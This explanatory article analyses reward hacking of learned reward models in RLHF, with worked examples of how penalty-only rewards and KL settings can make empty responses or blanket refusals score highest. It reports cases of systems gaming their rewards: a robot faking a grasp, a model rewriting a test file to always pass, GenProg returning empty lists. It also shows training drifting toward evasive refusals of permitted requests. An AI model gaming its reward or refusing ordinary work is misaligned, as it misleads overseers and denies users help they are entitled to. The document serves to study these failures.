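# Reward Hacking of Learned Reward Models: Why Imperfect Rewards Produce Empty and Other Degenerate Responses

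## What is a learned reward model, and what counts as hacking it?

Reward hacking means raising a numerical score during training in ways that do not improve the behaviour the score stands for, or that make it worse. In language model training, the score often comes from a second trained model, the reward model, which predicts how people would judge a response. No reward model predicts this perfectly, so a language model trained hard against one can end up producing responses that score well but help nobody, such as stock phrases, repetition, blanket refusals or, in the simplest case, empty responses. Training a language model against a reward model in this way is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which by 2023 had become the primary way of fine-tuning large language models before release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning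 from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

### How a response can be empty

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it takes in the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A sampling program picks one token accordingly and appends it, and the step repeats. One token carries no text. This is the end-of-sequence token: when it comes up, writing stops, and everything before it is the response. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then a product. With the prompt added, the standard formula, as in *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023), reads:

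P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) · P(end | x, y)

The length n can be zero. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) defines a string as a sequence of length zero or more. When n is zero, only the last factor remains, so P(empty | x) = P(end | x). In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible response a probability is called a policy, and the responses are its actions. The empty response is always one of these actions unless the developers block it, for instance with a minimum length.

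The empty response can also be surprisingly probable. Suppose a model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.001 at the start, and there is a good hundred-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9. That answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the empty response is nearly forty times more likely than that particular answer, though far less likely than all the substantial answers put together. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) reports this effect in a real translation system. For more than half the sentences in an English–German test set, the system gave its best score to the empty translation. The system seemed to work only because the usual approximate search missed these best-scoring translations in most cases, even when it kept 100 candidates.

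That result did not involve a reward model, but it matters for reward training because reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the policy already produces occasionally. A response with a one-in-a-thousand probability will appear dozens of times in a run of tens of thousands of samples.

### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to increase a reward, which someone has to supply. In a video game, the reward can be the points. But nobody has a formula for "a good answer to this question" or for many physical tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People recognise success at such tasks without being able to define it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a task for which researchers could write a reward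 function by hand, a simulated robot's backflip. Writing it took two hours, and the resulting flip was less elegant than one trained from about 900 human comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour.

People don't score everything directly, mostly because there is too much to score. During the hour the evaluator spent, the backflipping policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. A learned reward model lets a small amount of human judgement cover all of it. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because they found that people compare two clips much more consistently than they grade one.

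For language models, the procedure has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the standard version. That version started with a GPT-3 model that had already learned to imitate answers written by hired labelers.

1. Labelers compared responses. For each of about 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.
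2. The researchers fitted a reward model to those pairs. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number.
3. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy on a further 31,000 prompts, with the reward model's number as the reward and no human labels.

The second step rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model makes the probability that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

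P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Fitting means choosing the model's parameters so that the preferences people in fact expressed come out as probable as possible. For one pair, with w the response the labeler preferred and l the other, the quantity to minimise is

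loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82% of people would choose A. If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20, and training changes the scores only a little. If the labeler chose B, the loss is −log 0.18, or 1.70, and training moves the scores toward each other by much more. If 75 out of 100 labelers preferred A, the best-fitting difference would be log 3, about 1.1.

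Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing in the calculation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only differences between rewards, so a score of zero does not mean a response is worthless, nor does a positive score mean it is good. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

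In the third step the goal, in its plain form, is to make the expected score as large as possible:

maximise E[r(x, y)], with prompts x from the training set and responses y from the policy

If the policy gives A 30% of the time and B the rest, its expected score is 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95. Raising A's share to 60% raises the expected score to 1.4. The training algorithm repeatedly makes changes like this by sampling responses, scoring them, and raising the probability of those that did better than expected. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model as it was before this stage. Apart from that penalty, the objective depends only on the score, so what a person would think of y enters it only through r.

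### Kinds of learned scorer

Developers usually build a scalar reward model, the kind just described, from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs a single number. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this layer commonly reads the model's internal state at the end-of-sequence token. An empty response also has this token, directly after the prompt, so it also gets a number.

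A language-model judge receives the prompt, one or two responses and judging instructions, then writes a verdict, often after some paragraphs of reasoning. The verdict may name the better of two responses, or it may be a yes or no on whether an answer is correct, as in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025). Some judges are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. Others have had further training on preference data, and researchers tend to call these generative reward models.

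Trained verifiers learn from solutions labeled right or wrong, usually in mathematics or another field with definite answers, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models, which learn from the correctness of the final answer alone, from process reward models, which learn from labels on each step of the reasoning. The word "verifier" also covers programs with no learned parts that compare an answer with a known result or run code against tests.

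A model-based reward is a score given by any of these trained models. This is unrelated to model-based reinforcement learning, an older term for methods in which an agent learns or uses a model of its environment to predict what its actions will lead to.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is how well a response does what the designers intended. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding a policy that maximises the proxy while decreasing the true reward. For an arithmetic puzzle in which a test program assigns the proxy reward, *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines a hack as an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A model can achieve this by rewriting the test file so that it always reports success. For degenerate outputs, it is more useful to also count gains in proxy reward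 that leave the true reward unchanged, since a policy that was poor to begin with has little true reward to lose.

The puzzle is convenient because a computer can measure the true reward exactly by checking the arithmetic. Nobody can do that for ordinary conversation, so researchers often use a stand-in called a "gold" reward. This is typically a larger or better-trained scorer, whose scores they treat as the truth during an experiment.

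"Hacking" suggests intent, and none is needed. The update rule makes high-scoring responses more probable, whatever the reason for the score.

In 2017 OpenAI reported an early case of hacking a learned reward. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and its reward was learned from evaluators who watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. The robot instead learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. Casper and colleagues attributed this to the evaluators seeing only flat images of a three-dimensional scene, in which the two behaviours looked alike from that angle. OpenAI's team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

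The evaluators in this case wanted a grasp but approved of something that only looked like one, so a reward model could have predicted every one of their choices correctly and still given the trick a high score. The proxy can differ from the true reward because people's judgements don't match what the designers want, or because the reward model mispredicts those judgements. Fitting the model better can help only with the second problem.

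### Why hacking is not the same as low accuracy

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it scores the human's preferred response higher on comparisons held out of its training. The InstructGPT paper reports that its reward models agreed 72.4% of the time with the labelers whose comparisons they were trained on, and 69.6% of the time with other labelers. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models' accuracy had little room to improve.

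An error rate of 30% does not necessarily make a scorer easy to hack. People's choices between two similar answers can be close to random, and a scorer that errs for this reason will often be "wrong" about a pair without giving either response an undeserved score. Training on such a scorer can still improve a policy. The InstructGPT policies did improve, with labelers preferring the largest model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

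High accuracy, on the other hand, gives no guarantee. Suppose a reward model is right about everything except one peculiar kind of response, which it scores far above all others, and suppose the untrained policy produces that kind once in 10,000 times. A held-out test of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 responses, and about four times in five it will include no example of the flaw at all. A training run that draws 100,000 responses will meet it around ten times, and each time the algorithm will make it more probable. Held-out accuracy is an average over a fixed collection of responses, whereas the policy's responses change during training, and they change in the direction of whatever scores highest. (This also separates the problem from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh ones of the same kind.)

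Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested directly whether more accurate judges train better policies in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to judge creative writing, then used each judge to train a policy. An earlier checkpoint of one judge agreed with held-out labels 79.2% of the time and a later one 82.3%, but the earlier checkpoint trained the better policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size than judges that answered at once, but in seven of eight matched settings their policies had lower peak quality. In one run with a trained reasoning judge, the policy's quality rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By the step where it had fallen to 501, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542, although that judge was much less accurate on the held-out pairs and its policy never came near 803.

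These ratings come from a gold evaluator that is itself a language model, fitted to Reddit votes on short stories, and it seems to have weaknesses of its own. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from a policy at its highest-rated point began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare a sample of outputs from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those trained with the quick-answering judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to an even split to show which kind is better. It is therefore doubtful that the ranking of the two kinds of judge reflects which one produces better writing. The narrower finding, that the judge that scored better on held-out pairs was often the worse one to train against by a fixed standard, is better supported.

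Christiano and colleagues encountered a simpler form of the same problem in 2017 with the video game Pong. A program stood in for the human evaluators and preferred whichever clip earned more reward in the game. When it supplied comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model learned from clips of the policy's unskilled early play and captured only part of what mattered. The policy then began to play in ways those clips did not cover. In some runs it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence over and over. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changed prevented this.

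## Why can an empty response be the best-scoring answer?

In some of those Pong runs, the policy learned to avoid losing points but didn't learn to score them. A language model can fail in a similar way if its reward counts only faults.

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that doesn't offend people, and trains it on an offence score and nothing else. The score runs from 0 to 1. For the sake of the argument it is exactly right, and equals the share of readers who would take offence at response y to prompt x. The reward is

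r(x, y) = 1 − offence(x, y)

This reward is penalty-only, meaning it subtracts points for faults and gives no credit for content. The argument that an empty response can score best has three steps.

1. Offence can't fall below 0, so no response to any prompt can score above 1.
2. An empty response contains no words, so it contains no offensive words, and its offence score is 0.
3. Its reward is therefore 1, the highest possible, whatever the prompt was.

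Step 2 holds for a detector that looks for rude or hateful language in the response, because an empty response contains none. It could be disputed for a detector that also considers the prompt, since someone who has just written about a death in the family may well find silence offensive. But that detector would be counting the failure to answer as offence, so it would also be measuring usefulness.

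Other responses can tie with the empty one for the top score. A bread recipe, for example, might also offend nobody and score 1. Even a tie is a problem, because the reward doesn't favour the recipe over silence. For many requests, the empty response scores higher than any real answer, since almost any text of some length will bother somebody. If each sentence had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of bothering a given reader, a 30-sentence answer would bother about 3% of readers.

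Take a user who asks for a joke, and four possible replies with made-up scores:

| Reply | Offence | Usefulness | Reward (1 − offence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.998 |
| Bland joke | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.970 |
| Good joke | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.920 |

The reward ranks the replies in reverse order of usefulness. If the policy starts by giving each reply a quarter of the time, its average reward is 0.972. The empty response and the refusal score above that average and both jokes score below it, so training makes the two useless replies more likely and the jokes less likely.

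*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states that maximising a proxy reward can lead to hacking if an output with low true reward has a higher proxy reward than the output with the highest true reward. Here, the good joke is clearly the best reply, but the empty response has a higher proxy reward (1 compared with 0.92).

The scores in the table are correct. If 8% of readers would dislike the good joke, its offence score should be 0.08, and a more accurate detector would produce the same table. The reward is flawed because it leaves out the usefulness column.

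### How much should offence count?

The obvious repair is to give credit for usefulness and subtract offence with some weight λ (lambda):

R(x, y) = usefulness(x, y) − λ · offence(x, y)

The weight sets how many points of usefulness one point of offence costs. At λ = 1 the good joke scores 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.82 and easily comes first. Larger weights change the order:

| λ | Empty | Refusal | Bland joke | Good joke | Highest |
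|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.47 | 0.82 | Good joke |
| 10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Bland joke |
| 20 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.10 | −0.70 | Refusal |
| 60 | 0 | −0.02 | −1.30 | −3.90 | Empty |

The highest-scoring response changes at the values of λ where the top two scores are equal. The good joke has 0.4 more usefulness than the bland one and 0.05 more offence, so they tie when 0.05λ = 0.4, or λ = 8. The bland joke and the refusal tie when 0.028λ = 0.4, or λ is about 14.3. The refusal and the empty response tie when 0.002λ = 0.1, or λ = 50. Above 50, the empty response scores highest, even though the reward now includes usefulness.

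Dividing R by λ gives usefulness/λ − offence and doesn't change the ranking of the replies. As λ grows, the usefulness term approaches zero, leaving only −offence. A developer who keeps raising λ after each embarrassing output is therefore moving towards a penalty-only reward.

Whether a weight of 8 is large or small depends on the scale used for usefulness. If usefulness ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, every threshold would be ten times higher. The thresholds also differ between prompts, while λ usually stays the same for all of them. Suppose another user asks for a joke about politicians, and both jokes offend twice as many readers. The good joke then loses to the bland one at λ = 4. With λ set to 6, the highest-scoring reply is the good joke for the first user and the bland joke for the second.

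Small errors at the low end of the offence scale can change which response scores highest. Suppose the detector scores the refusal at 0.01 instead of 0.002, a difference few accuracy tests would pick up. The refusal then never scores highest, whatever the weight. The bland joke leads from a weight of 8 to about 16.7, and beyond that the empty response wins. With the refusal at 0.002, the empty response needed a weight of 50 to win.

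A very small λ can make an offensive response score highest. If the candidates also include a nasty joke with a usefulness of 1.0 and an offence of 0.6, it outscores the good joke when λ is below about 0.19. The good joke therefore scores highest when λ is between about 0.19 and 8. That range is wide for one prompt, but a developer has to find a single weight that works across thousands of prompts.

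One way to choose weights is to start from the order the responses should have. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) do this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They break a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response contains a short apology or judgmental language, and a language model estimates the probability that each is true. The reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score of a reward model for helpfulness. To fit the weights, the researchers generate responses whose correct order follows from the policy. In the joke example, λ would have to be between about 1.7 and 8 to rank the responses, from best to worst, as good joke, bland joke, refusal, empty response, nasty joke.

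Such a fit covers only the kinds of response in its data. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, Mu and colleagues give an example set of one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The set has no empty response, so the comparisons don't directly determine where one would rank.

Even with a well-chosen weight, a bad output can slow training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* describes one that starts out more probable than the best output and has a proxy reward above the policy's current average but below the best output's. The policy may stall around such an output. At λ = 5, the nasty joke scores −2, so a policy that mostly tells nasty jokes has an average reward well below zero. The empty response scores 0, so early training would make it more probable, even though the good joke scores 0.5.

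### The sorted list with nothing in it

An empty output can also score best when the scorer isn't learned. GenProg repairs faulty programs by making random changes to their code, running the variants against a set of tests, and keeping and recombining those that pass more of them. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in sorted order. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such incidents, GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which the tests accepted as sorted.

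In an earlier account, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, gives the fix as "always output the empty set" and adds that more tests yield a better repair. Neither account reports how often this happened, so the evidence is anecdotal, but the logic is easy to check. A list a₁, …, aₙ is in order if aᵢ ≤ aᵢ₊₁ for every neighbouring pair. An empty list has no neighbouring pairs, so none can be out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. With that check, an empty list would pass only if the input were also empty.

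Weimer describes another repair that looks more like a blanket refusal. A small web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to a server. GenProg had five tests of the server's ordinary functions and one example of the attack, and it closed the hole by removing POST handling. Adding a sixth test led to a high-quality repair.

His advice to people who write tests for such systems includes the question "Can the empty program pass it?" One of his examples of a poor test is a line of code that passes any program whose output doesn't contain a certain bad string. That is a penalty-only reward with one forbidden phrase. Unexpected behaviour of this kind also occurs outside evolved programs. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add 26 further anecdotes from across machine learning and conclude that it is commonplace in modern AI.

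It is unclear who first applied this argument to chatbots, but *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) contains an early version. It points out that a model that answers every prompt with "I do not know how to respond" is unlikely to offend but is a poor conversationalist. The researchers therefore had people rate engagingness and safety separately. Some of their models were much safer than BlenderBot, then the state of the art, and about as engaging, so the conflict in the joke example does not always occur. *Constitutional AI* (2022) makes the same point about an assistant that always answers "I don't know".

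*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) also uses non-offensiveness as an example of a reward, but to show that plain reward maximisation concentrates a policy on its top-scoring outputs. A mathematical appendix to the companion post, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, defines the reward as the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so this reward is penalty-only in the strict sense. A text that is certain to be inoffensive, such as an empty one, gets the maximum reward of 0.

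### Incomplete rewards and unfamiliar inputs

An empty response can also score highest for a reason unrelated to penalties. A reward model that learns from comparisons is trained only on the responses in those comparisons. If no labeler ever saw an empty response, the loss has no term for one, and its score is whatever the network computes from a prompt followed directly by the end-of-sequence token. A reward model that gives the good joke 2.0 might give the empty response −3 or 2.6, and the only way to find out is to measure it. A score of 2.6 would be a mistake that a policy trained against the reward model could exploit.

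The policy behaves the same way in both cases, but the fixes differ. When a scorer misjudges blank text because its training data contained none, developers can add empty responses to the comparisons and have labelers mark them as worse. When the reward is incomplete, another million offence labels will still leave the empty response at 0 offence, because that is the correct score. Developers can tell the cases apart by giving a careful person the same criterion and the same empty response. If the person also gives it top marks, the criterion is missing something, but if the person marks it down, the scorer is wrong.

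In *GLaM* (2021), researchers measured how often their language model produced toxic text by sampling 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts and scoring them with the Perspective API, which estimates the probability that people would find a text rude or disrespectful. The API doesn't accept empty strings, so the researchers assigned empty continuations a toxicity of 0.0, noting that these could represent a chatbot refusing to respond. That is a reasonable score for evaluating toxicity, which is how they used it. But if low toxicity were the whole reward, an empty response would get a perfect score. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports actual empty outputs from a GPT2-XL model, which sometimes produced only the end-of-sequence token after detoxification.

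A learned reward can also be incomplete because of what people chose to reward. *Constitutional AI* reports that crowdworkers in an earlier project by the same researchers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and that this led the assistant to often refuse controversial questions. A reward model that predicted those crowdworkers' judgments perfectly would also have favoured evasion.

### Where penalty-only rewards occur

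Inoffensiveness alone would be a strange reward for training a commercial chatbot, but penalty-only terms are common inside larger rewards. The joke example shows that a heavy enough weight on such a term can produce the same result.

Rewards for avoiding toxic language come closest to making an empty response the best-scoring one. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) defines its task as writing a continuation that flows naturally from the prompt and contains no toxicity, and trains the policy on a reward that arrives after the last word. A toxicity score can measure only the absence of toxicity, which an empty continuation satisfies, so something else has to ensure that the model writes anything at all. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rewards low toxicity but also specificity, giving more credit for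 rarer words to discourage "vacuous phrases". An empty reply would do well on the toxicity reward but earn nothing for specificity.

Length penalties have the same form. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name the emotions a person shows. The original reward ignored synonyms, and extra words could only improve the chance of a match, so the model produced long lists of emotion words. To stop this, the researchers tried three penalties, each of which gives 1 to any answer no longer than the reference answer and less to longer ones. For a reference of length 4 and an answer of length 8, the three formulas give 1/(8 − 4 + 1) = 0.2, 4/8 = 0.5 and log 4/log 8 ≈ 0.67. Answers of length 4 and length 0 both get 1. The researchers apply the penalty to rewards that include accuracy, and an empty list matches no emotions, so here the rest of the reward should keep the empty answer from scoring best.

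Developers of general chatbots often score harmlessness separately from helpfulness, and a harmlessness score can easily become penalty-only. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that strong models that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank low on harmlessness. The rank correlation was −0.57, where −1 means exactly opposite orders. This figure is rough because it covers only about ten models, but it fits the joke example, as does the benchmark's explanation that helpfulness favours detailed answers while harmlessness favours rejection.

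Some developers have written their criteria with this in mind. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) has annotators rate harmlessness from −3 to 3, and its guidelines give bare refusals and answers with no meaningful information a 0. To score above 0, a response has to make some effort to reduce harm, such as explaining the danger. An empty response therefore doesn't get the top score, as it would on a scale that only penalizes harm. It would still rank above a useful answer with a mildly harmful remark, which gets −1, unless the helpfulness score makes up the difference.

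Another option is to multiply instead of subtracting. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that OpenAI used in the safety training of GPT-5. One model scores a response's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product. The safety score on its own is penalty-only, since any response that fully complies with the policy gets 1. If safety is taken as 1 − offence and helpfulness as usefulness, the replies to the joke request score as follows:

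- empty response: 0 × 1 = 0
- refusal: 0.1 × 0.998 ≈ 0.10
- bland joke: 0.5 × 0.97 ≈ 0.49
- good joke: 0.9 × 0.92 ≈ 0.83

There is no weight to set incorrectly, and a response with no helpfulness always scores lower than one with any, unless the other response has a safety score of 0, in which case they tie. This could be a problem for requests where every direct answer violates the policy, so Yuan and colleagues also count indirect helpfulness, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safe alternative, and a considerate refusal then scores higher than an empty response. This approach requires the helpfulness model to score blank text close to 0, but a learned model may not have been trained on any blank text.

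## Why does training settle on a single output, and what does the KL penalty change?

Korbak and colleagues show that when training maximises reward alone, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, however small its lead. They call this distribution collapse. It makes a top score for the empty response much more harmful than it would be if training only made empty responses slightly more common.

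The proof is short. For a given prompt, the expected reward is an average of the scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y), summed over all responses y

Expected reward is an average of the rewards for each output, weighted by probability, so it reaches the highest reward only when all the probability is on outputs with that reward. In the joke example, where the reward is 1 minus offence, a policy that gives the empty response 90% of the time and the refusal 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.998 = 0.9998. Giving the empty response every time raises this to 1. The gain is only 0.0002, but the objective has no penalty for taking it, so the best policy would be the same even if the empty response's reward were only one billionth higher than the refusal's.

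If several responses tie for the top score, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such ties are normal when a verifier only marks answers right or wrong. A policy that always gives the same right answer then scores as well as one that gives many different right answers.

In practice, training tends to favour one of them anyway. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised policy that has one adjustable number per response and climbs the expected reward in very small steps. If pᵢ is the probability of response i, and aᵢ is its score minus the policy's current average, then

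rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Training scales the push on each response by that response's probability, so the more common of two equally good responses pulls further ahead. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse unavoidable. The collapse slows when the best responses tie exactly, because once the worse responses become rare, the remaining ones score close to the average and their aᵢ are close to zero.

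The formula also shows that training can take a long time to reach the empty response. Suppose that before reward training the policy gives the empty response with probability 0.001, the refusal with 0.049, the bland joke with 0.45 and the good joke with 0.50. Its average reward is about 0.946. The push on the bland joke is 0.45 × 0.024, or about 0.011, and the push on the empty response is 0.001 × 0.054, about 200 times smaller. Early training would therefore mostly replace good jokes with bland ones, and a short run might end before the policy settles on the empty response. The proof identifies the best policy under the objective, but not how close a particular run will come to it.

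### The "Paris" experiment

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, trained the language model GPT-2 with a reward of 1 for any text that contained a chosen word and 0 for any other text. One of the words was "Paris", which appeared in about one in 2,000 of GPT-2's texts before this training. Many ordinary sentences contain "Paris", and repeating the word adds no reward. Yet the policy trained on this reward alone repeated "Paris" again and again. A plausible reason is that the algorithm raises the probability of every token in a rewarded text, including any extra mentions of "Paris".

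Another experiment by Khalifa and colleagues shows how much the outcome depends on whether many texts share the top score. They first gave a reward of 1 to any text that a classifier labelled "very positive", and 0 otherwise. Many texts can earn that 1, and the policy's samples were varied but poor, for example "High quality performance high quality performance product". They then multiplied this reward by the original GPT-2's probability for the text, which typically leaves only one text with the top score. All 10,000 samples from the resulting policy were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting local journalism.

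### Collapse with a perfect reward

Korbak and colleagues argue that collapse is a separate problem from a misspecified reward. Even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly, the policy that maximised it would still give only the single best response. Which response that is depends on the quality of the reward. If the reward were usefulness minus offence, the collapsed policy would tell the same good joke to everyone who asked for one, whereas with a reward of 1 minus offence it would give them an empty response.

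Diversity also falls in tasks where the reward has few flaws. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains a model to write database queries, which a computer can check by running them. In a run without a KL penalty, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across responses, and is zero when one response has all of it. The run's accuracy also levelled off early, because a policy that has stopped producing varied responses has few differences in reward to learn from.

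Whether it is bad to give only the best response depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that one might want only the best translation or summary. But they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor. The translation system whose most probable output was often the empty string is an extreme example of such poor output.

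### Adding the KL penalty

The usual countermeasure is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, the language model as it was before reward training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every response and positive otherwise. Training now maximises

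J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β (beta) sets the price of moving away. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts. One is a bonus for entropy, and the other is a bonus for responses that the reference model finds likely.

Calculus gives the best policy directly, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out step by step.

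1. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another can't raise J. Apart from a constant, the gain from adding a sliver to response y is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).
2. That quantity must therefore have the same value, c, for every response. If it didn't, shifting probability towards the response with the larger value would help.
3. Solving r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = c for π(y) gives π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−c/β). The last factor is the same for every response, and the probabilities have to add up to 1, so

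π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy, π\*, is the reference model with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dymetman gives a second proof by rearranging the objective into J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only maximum. Any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π\*.

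### Four replies at five strengths

With the reference probabilities given above, the formula can be worked out for the joke request. The reward is 1 minus offence, and the 1 cancels out, so each response's weight is π₀(y) · exp(−offence/β). At β = 0.1 the weights are:

- empty response: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001
- refusal: 0.049 × 0.980 = 0.048
- bland joke: 0.45 × 0.741 = 0.333
- good joke: 0.50 × 0.449 = 0.225

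They add up to 0.607, so the bland joke has a probability of 0.333/0.607, or 55%. Other values of β give very different policies:

| β | Empty | Refusal | Bland joke | Good joke | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.2% | 46.1% | 48.7% | Good joke |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.9% | 54.9% | 37.0% | Bland joke |
| 0.01 | 1.6% | 63.0% | 35.2% | 0.3% | Refusal |
| 0.001 | 13.1% | 86.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | Refusal |
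| 0.0002 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | Empty |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two responses are equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in the logarithms of their reference probabilities. As β falls, the bland joke becomes more likely than the good one at 0.05 / log(0.50/0.45), or about 0.47. The refusal overtakes the bland joke at about 0.013, and the empty response overtakes the refusal at about 0.0005.

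No value of β raises the good joke's probability above its initial 50%. The joke has the lowest reward of the four responses, so any reward training makes it less likely. The KL penalty can only limit this drop by keeping the trained model close to the reference model, which is the source of any usefulness that remains.

The smaller values in the table are realistic. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as commonly used, and calculate that at this value a reward gap of 0.1 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of more than 10⁴³. But like the weight on offence, β has to be judged against the scale of the reward, and the right value also depends on the reference model. For a right-or-wrong reward, Dymetman calculates that a policy needs a β of about 0.23 to be right 90% of the time if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and twice that if the reference model is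 right half the time.

Some developers have therefore set a target for the divergence and adjusted β automatically to meet it. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models did this with a feedback controller, which raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, changing β by at most 2% per update.

### The Bayesian reading

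Bayesian statistics multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula for π\* has the same form. Korbak and colleagues take the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, which makes π\* the posterior. Training with a KL penalty then approximates that posterior with a neural network.

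If the reward in the joke example is log(1 − offence), the logarithm of the probability that a reader takes no offence, then the evidence factor at β = 1 is 1 − offence. The posterior is what a statistician would believe about an unseen reply after learning that one randomly chosen reader wasn't offended by it. The good joke gets 0.50 × 0.92 = 0.46 and the bland joke 0.45 × 0.97 = 0.44, so learning that one reader wasn't offended barely changes their relative probabilities.

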